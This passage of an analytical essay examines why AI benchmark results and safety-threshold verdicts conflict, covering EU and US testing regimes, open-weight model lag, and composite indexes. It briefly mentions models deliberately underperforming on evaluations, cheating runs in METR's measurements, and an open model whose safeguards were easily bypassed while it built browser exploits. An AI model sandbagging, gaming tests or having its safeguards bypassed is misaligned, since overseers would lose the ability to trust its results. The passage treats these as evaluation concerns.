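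Computing has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training ends, and no choice of prompt or scaffold changes it. But it measures what went into a model, and newer models do much more with the same amount. Epoch AI (2026) lists estimates of training computing next to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its composite of many benchmarks:

| Model | Training computing (operations) | Above the EU threshold? | ECI |
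|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 148 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 150 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used about a quarter as much computing as GPT-4 but scores 22 points higher, nearly three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The computing figures are estimates, and Epoch calls the one for GPT-5 speculative. But Kimi K2.5 would reach the threshold only if it used over 70% more computing than estimated.

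The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider: the model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, number of business and individual users, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. In assessing those results, the Commission looks at how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

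Annex XIII doesn't specify a benchmark, version or pass mark. A correction like FrontierMath's therefore can't change a model's legal status by itself, and the Commission can discount a score from a poor scaffold. But without a specified test and pass mark, a developer below the computing threshold can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies. The Commission may change the computing threshold and add benchmarks through secondary legislation.

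Most of the detail about testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. In the safety and security chapter, they promise valid and reproducible evaluations. Their elicitation must match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model, with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Normally they must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

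Signatories also define levels of risk in terms of capabilities and add a safety margin in case their tests understated the model's capabilities. This is close to the unequal-cost rule, because the company has to act before the measured score reaches the threshold. Each company chooses its own margin, but the Commission can check that choice by requesting information and running its own evaluations. The act set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over these models.

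### What is public about US testing

In the United States, testing before release goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI is the government's main contact for AI companies that want their systems tested, and it also has orders to evaluate leading Chinese models. It has much more access than an ordinary customer. In a July 2026 comparison, it ran Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do.

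A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell which score, if any, would lead officials to delay a model.

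According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework covers the cyber risk of certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones so far. This is odd because a mistake about an open model is the hardest to undo. CAISI does test open models from China and publishes detailed results, so the public knows more about how the government evaluates those models than about how it decides on American ones.

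### How far the leading Chinese open-weight models trail

The case for extra safeguards on closed models depends partly on how soon anyone will be able to download an equally capable model. Estimates of this delay for 2026 range from about two to eight months, sometimes for the same model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, had one of the widest spreads. By DeepSeek's own figures it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were some two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, from eight months earlier. CAISI's scores show where the disagreement comes from:

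| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, unpublished puzzles | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language), private | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
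| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |

The two models are on average less than a point apart on the last six tests. DeepSeek trails by 14 to 17 points on the first three, none of which were in DeepSeek's report. The report's figures could all be accurate and still make the model look better than it is. CAISI reproduced the report's GPQA Diamond score while checking the set-up.

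CAISI combines the results with a method from school examinations, item response theory. Model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for its time horizons. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Opus 4.6 got 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas equal weight, and divides that weight equally among the benchmarks within an area. ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond are the only tests in their areas, so each has a fifth of the weight, and PortBench has a tenth. The three tests on which DeepSeek did worst therefore account for half of the verdict.

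That weighting is defensible, and CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results. The mathematics tests can't show much of a gap because every leading model scores above 90% on them. The two unpublished tests suggest that DeepSeek does less well on problems it couldn't have trained on. But DeepSeek also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so some of the deficit probably comes from weakness in particular skills, such as hacking, and not only from unfamiliar problems.

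CAISI's figure also warrants caution. CAISI is part of an agency that aims to advance American leadership in AI, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI's test budgets were also fairly small, at half a million weighted tokens for each SWE-bench Verified task. It acknowledges that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. It used the same scaffold and budget for every model, but these may not have lowered every model's score by the same number of points.

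### Four months or eight

Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months over the period from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. "Not significantly better" means that the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resampled data sets, so a model can count as having caught up while its score is still lower. If Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the lag would be six months, which accounts for half of the difference between Epoch's estimate and CAISI's estimate of eight months.

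The measured lag between closed and open models also depends on which release date it is counted from. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. The lag is over eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, the model Kimi K2.6 matched, and five months if counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, when closed models moved past that level.

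The remaining difference comes largely from the tests. Epoch's index relies mainly on public benchmarks, and Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. The index also leaves out models that companies haven't released. Both limitations would make four months an underestimate.

Evaluators reached a similar range of verdicts on GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) disputes that, because the model did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked up when a closed model first matched GLM-5.2's score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. UK AISI compared models on narrow cyber tasks and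 on cyber ranges, which involve long attacks on simulated networks.

| Tests | Closed model matched | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's coding comparison | Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 at most |
| Artificial Analysis' index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| UK narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| US cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| US tests in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | 7 |

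Even with the same tester and subject, using longer tasks changed the answer from four months to seven. The prompt also affected scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a Z.ai prompt that mostly specifies the answer format, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

### Kimi K3 and later models

A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and assessments disagreed even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline largely on the Arena, where users preferred Kimi K3 to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for building web interfaces. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. The tests that Moonshot itself chose therefore didn't show that it had caught the leader.

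The British and American institutes tested K3 together and published their results four days before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). They asked it to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These tests were preliminary and covered only cybersecurity, so they don't contradict users who liked K3's web pages. A system built on K3 also passed none of the ten research mathematics problems in First Proof's third batch.

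K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best models had managed six or seven. K3 therefore misses a milestone that requires a model to usually succeed, but one success in ten may be enough to cross a safety threshold, because an attacker can often try again.

Later estimates of the lag still vary by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's estimate that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, trails by six to seven months on cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months from METR's time horizons.

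*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in June 2026 and projected that the gap between open and closed models would close on 3 December. Dborin doubted the projection because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. The gap had not closed by then. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a related index and put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The same model had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until the next open release, so estimates made at release show a smaller lag than averages over time, such as Epoch's.

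For defenders, preparing too late is again worse than preparing too early. A hospital that expects attackers to have a new hacking ability in eight months could face it after four, so it should plan around the shorter credible estimates for cybersecurity, even if six or seven months is the better central guess.

A regulator also needs to know what an open model can do, which can't be learned from how far it lags behind the leading models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and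 benefits when an open model compares poorly, but the Firefox result came from Epoch. If a safety threshold covers building such exploits, GLM-5.3 has crossed it, regardless of its lag.

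## Choosing and combining sources

Estimates of how far open models trail conflict for much the same reasons as verdicts on coding and mathematics. Nine such disagreements from 2023 to 2026 compare as follows:

| Case | What differed | Size of the gap | Did rankings change? | Cause found? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2023 | How the harness read answers | 15 points | Yes | Yes | New harness code and reruns |
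| OpenAI's o3 | Model, budget and tasks | 15 points (FrontierMath), 23–47 (ARC-AGI-1) | Yes, on FrontierMath | Partly | Nothing |
| Coding scaffolds | Agent software | Up to 48 points | Sometimes | Yes | Nothing; both scores are valid |
| SWE-bench Verified and Pro | Faulty tests, memorised answers, graders | 24 points between tests and maintainers | Yes, when graders judged quality | Partly | OpenAI withdrew its support; others didn't |
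| FrontierMath repairs | Faulty problems | 37 points (GPT-5.5) | Hardly | Yes | Version 2 |
| Research mathematics | Choice of problems | 95 points (GPT-6 Astra) | Too few models in common | Mostly | A more exact milestone |
| METR's time horizon | Rule for cheating runs | 11 to over 270 hours | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Forecasts and bets | Version, tester and rules | 6 points (OSWorld) | Sometimes | Mostly | An organiser's ruling, or annulment |
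| Safety thresholds | Tests and required certainty | Lag of 2 to 8 months | Yes | Mostly | Nothing; officials and companies acted under doubt |

In all nine cases, a reasonable threshold falls between the conflicting results, so the verdict depends on the source.

Rankings held up best when maintainers only repaired the tasks. Terminal-Bench's corrections, FrontierMath's second version and METR's revised suite all changed scores a lot but left the models in nearly the same order. OSWorld is an exception, since its revision raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and lowered that of OpenAI's agent. Rankings changed more easily when testers altered something that suits one model better than another, such as the scaffold or how the harness parses answers.

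An independent score isn't always more accurate than a developer's. Independent testing protects against a developer's choice of settings, as with o3, but an error in the answer key makes everyone's scores wrong. Epoch AI had no stake in GPT-5.5, yet its first Tier 4 score for the model was about half the later one.

Testers found the cause of a disagreement most easily when they could change one thing at a time. Hugging Face ran three programs on the same eight models, so it could see which differences mattered. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that for the o3 preview. Finding the cause seldom ended the disagreement. Only the MMLU and FrontierMath cases ended with a technical repair.

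### Putting many tests on one scale

Some conflicts disappear once the scores are on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which adds a slope to the item response model that CAISI uses:

$$\text{expected score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all three together, using 59 benchmarks and 264 models according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

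Epoch's own example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ:

| Model's ability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Suppose the milestone is a score of 70%. A model with an ability of 150 passes on ARC-AGI and fails on WeirdML, though both results are consistent with that ability. The results conflict because the same 70% threshold corresponds to an ability of 149.4 on ARC-AGI and 156 on WeirdML. Any model between those values will pass the first test and fail the second. That 6.6-point range is wide, because Epoch AI found at the index's launch that a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

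A model that scored 72% on both tests would look more consistent but fit the formula worse. Its WeirdML score would imply an ability of 157 and its ARC-AGI score 150. A simple least-squares fit to the two scores gives about 151, much closer to the ARC-AGI figure, because ARC-AGI is the steeper benchmark, and a steep benchmark measures ability more precisely when the model's ability is near the benchmark's difficulty. Far from that level, scores on a steep benchmark bunch near 0% or 100% and give little information about ability.

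The index depends on the quality of its scores. Epoch keeps each model's best score on each benchmark across effort settings and hosts. This suits the question of what a model can do at most, but it favours models that people have tested in more ways. Many scores come from outside leaderboards or developers. Epoch acknowledges that developers may report selectively, and tries to limit the bias by adding its own runs and independent results. Adding more benchmarks may not cancel out differences in scaffolds because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, scaffold effects don't average to zero. A model that usually runs in better scaffolds could therefore keep that advantage in any composite.

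### Is one scale enough?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the method behind the ECI. The paper concedes that it is "of course not the case" that a single number captures all of a model's capabilities, but uses one for simplicity. The original data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula explained 81% of the variation on average. That is a good fit, but the test was easy because the formula was predicting the same scores used to fit it, and the models ranged from very weak to very strong. Separating GPT-4 from GPT-5 is much easier than separating two leading models.

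A better check used METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the index's ability scores and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% across 18 individual benchmarks. METR's horizons have since become one of the index's inputs, so anyone repeating the check would have to remove them first.

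The exceptions showed specialisation that cannot be seen in a single number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found a similar pattern across most generations of Claude, although Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general ability in mathematics.

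Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates ability from benchmarks in one field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. The mathematics score is the better guide for a mathematics milestone, but it can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in coding, because the method scales every field to the same overall pace.

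In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to each of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and to 448 GPQA questions. On MMLU-Pro, models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

These figures are weaker evidence against a single scale than they seem. They count any two different answers, including two different wrong ones. If two models each got 70% of questions right and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of questions and they would seldom choose the same wrong option, so they would disagree on about half. At 80% accuracy, they would disagree on about 36%. The stronger models mostly disagreed less than this, which suggests that they tend to get the same questions wrong. The ECI also predicts only the share of questions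 a model gets right, so two models can have identical scores and different mistakes without contradicting it.

Yang and Wang attribute the disagreement to systematic differences between models, because the prompts were fixed and the models answered without random sampling. But part of the disagreement may come from the prompt, since a fixed prompt can suit one model better than another. In an experiment with fragile and robust questions, Parupudi found that changing the format could make a single model fail most of the questions it had answered correctly.

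Two models can reach the same accuracy milestone and still lead a researcher to different conclusions, which matters especially to people who want to swap one model for another. Yang and Wang had eight models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 from human graders. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.0, an annotator that was 85% accurate and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators with nearly 94% accuracy but biased errors produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

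### How a composite index changes its verdict

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, which makes it easier to understand than the ECI, but its scores depend directly on which tests are included. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 on version 4.1.1 in August and 51 on version 4.3 a month later, so the model would have met a milestone of 60 in August but not in September.

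Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, uses nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each for knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. It widened the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. The published scores show where most of the new gap comes from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
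|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2 (physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four tests were new or revised in version 5, and together they account for at least 11 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis kept from the previous version.

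Artificial Analysis (2026) had doubled the weight of private test material to 40% in September to make the index harder to game, and version 5 raised it to 60%. If open models owe some of their public scores to training on similar tasks, the wider gap in version 5 is closer to the truth. But Kimi's weights were not yet public when version 5 came out. The best model that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader, so the size of the gap depended on whether Kimi counted as open.

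First place also depends on the weights. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Moving a tenth of the total weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would add about 1.5 points to Opus 5.5's score and 3 to Astra's, which would probably put Astra ahead. The effort setting changes the score far more, since Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at low effort, for about a tenth of the cost.

Some of the weighting is hard to see because it comes from how scores are scaled. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a 100-point lead adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of that lead without changing the test's official weight of 15%.

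An index that keeps changing its tests shows long trends poorly. Globaia switched its chart of AI progress to the ECI in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to link old and new models. But when linked scores are refitted, a model's score can shift even if nobody has retested the model. A milestone set at an ECI of 160 should therefore specify the date of the estimate.

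### More tests, but not more copies

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested whether selecting a few good benchmarks works better than keeping them all. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, with about 90% of the possible combinations missing. They estimated each configuration's ability from the available scores and checked how well the resulting order predicted rankings on benchmarks they had held back.

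Using the full pool of benchmarks instead of ten selected ones raised the average correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 in the stricter comparison, a modest but statistically clear gain. Old, easy tests helped because they still separate weaker models.

A large pool of benchmarks can contain many near-copies of the same test, which would dominate an average. Lin and Lin gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added several copies of an existing benchmark, models moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with this adjustment and 1.95 without it. The adjustment made rankings more stable but hardly affected predictive accuracy. It could backfire when models had scores for different tests within a group of similar ones. They fixed this by computing the weights separately for each model.

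For a coding milestone, several benchmarks related to SWE-bench shouldn't count as independent confirmations. The study can't show whether the scores were reported honestly or elicited well, because both the fitting data and the checking data came from developers.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks their main scientific product is rankings. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he observes that image-recognition models usually ranked in the same order on different datasets. The order held even when researchers retrained the models on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

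Milestones such as "above 80%" are claims about absolute scores, which are less dependable than rankings if Hardt is right. The repairs to FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench support this. But he doesn't extend his confidence in rankings to today's language models, because they may have had different amounts of practice on the test material and most rankings now combine many tasks. Combining rankings is like combining votes, and adding a weak model to some popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top. A fixed weighted average avoids this problem, but its order still depends on the weights.

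Hardt proposes correcting for unequal preparation by training every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. That would make comparisons fairer, but outsiders often can't retrain a closed model, and the test would measure the retrained model rather than the one people use. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

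Some absolute claims are safe, such as the claim that Astra proved Erdős problem 126. That result doesn't need to transfer to another dataset, because the milestone is the proof itself. Absolute claims are riskier when they use a percentage on one set of tasks as a measure of a wider ability.

### What disclosure can fix

Zhang and colleagues make a strong case that testers should always disclose an agent's scaffold. In one example they cite, adding a search tool to an otherwise identical scaffold reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Naming the product may not be enough, though, because companies update their coding agents frequently and outsiders can't always obtain an old version.

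Every Eval Ever, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, offers a shared format for evaluation results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that each record covers who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the score. The database holds results for more than 22,000 models on 2,200 benchmarks, many of them variants of popular ones. Contributors can't quietly delete or overwrite a record, and conflicting results stay visible side by side.

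The collection has already shown that testers report the temperature less than 25% of the time and name the platform that served the model 2% of the time, although the host affected every model tested in Epoch's GPQA Diamond experiment. The format allows blank fields, which is sensible because strict rules would keep out most existing results. The project can therefore expose missing information but can't supply it. Coverage is also weaker for human-preference votes and for tests with several agents.

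Ganhotra asks for an audit trail with every leaderboard. It would record how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, what the maintainers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should give a second score for that part. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score would show exactly how many of the tasks without a known flaw Claude Opus 5 solved. Outsiders can't calculate that number from what OpenAI published.

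Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as the Expert-SWE test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without describing the tasks. But publishing the flaws in each private task would reveal much of the task. An outside auditor with confidential access could publish only totals, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

Better records would have shortened the MMLU dispute and probably much of the argument about o3. They wouldn't have settled the METR case, because the testers had already published all three estimates and explained the difference. People still need a way to decide once they know why the numbers conflict.

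### Procedures for three kinds of user

A forecasting question should name one source in advance, so that nobody can choose the result after seeing the scores. This should preferably be the source that produced the starting figure, and the question should also specify the version and fallback rules. Composite indexes need extra care because they can change quickly. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, went from version 4.1.1 to version 5 in under three months. The forecaster should settle the question by the agreed source, but check for later corrections before drawing lessons from the result.

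The most serious objection to choosing a source in advance is that the source may turn out to be wrong. In 2025, people who had judged the models' mathematical ability correctly lost to people who had guessed FrontierMath's faulty score. For most questions, though, choosing the source afterwards is worse, because whoever chooses it also decides who wins.

Developers, by contrast, need to find out and show what their system can do. They should look for the strongest result that a sceptical outsider would accept. That means trying good scaffolds and generous budgets on practice tasks, freezing the best set-up, and running it on new tasks. They should publish the cost, the effort setting and the number of set-ups they tried, along with a score from a standard scaffold. An outside tester should then repeat the run.

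Reporting the best result from many set-ups favors a company that can afford to try a thousand of them. Running the best set-up again removes the luck involved in picking it, but the company keeps its advantage from the larger search. That is a decisive objection to a claim that one company's model is better than another's. It is a weaker objection to a claim only that an AI system can do the task, because an expensive search can still find a method that works.

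Regulators should require several sources and decide beforehand what happens when they conflict. A sensible minimum is the developer's strongest result, a government test with the safeguards switched off, and a private test from a third party. The conflict rule should reflect the unequal costs of a miss and a false alarm, but that doesn't always mean acting on a single warning. Suppose each of three tests detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated:

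| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act if any test flags the model | 0.8% | 27% |
| Act if at least two tests do | 10.4% | 2.8% |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, requiring two flags causes less expected harm than acting on one, unless the model had more than about a 22% chance of being dangerous before the tests. Real tests also share weaknesses. If all three testers use the same poor scaffold, they may all miss the same ability, and three reassuring results would be only slightly better evidence than one. The regulator should therefore require different tasks and scaffolds, and treat a model's failure on a small budget as inconclusive.

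A fair objection is that such a rule would be out of date almost as soon as it took effect, because leading tests now saturate within months, while laws take years to change. The best answer is for the law to set the number and type of sources and the rule for resolving conflicts between them, and for a technical body to choose the tests and pass marks each year. The drawback is that developers couldn't know the pass mark far in advance. Publishing the list before any affected model is tested would at least stop officials or companies from choosing tests to fit the result.
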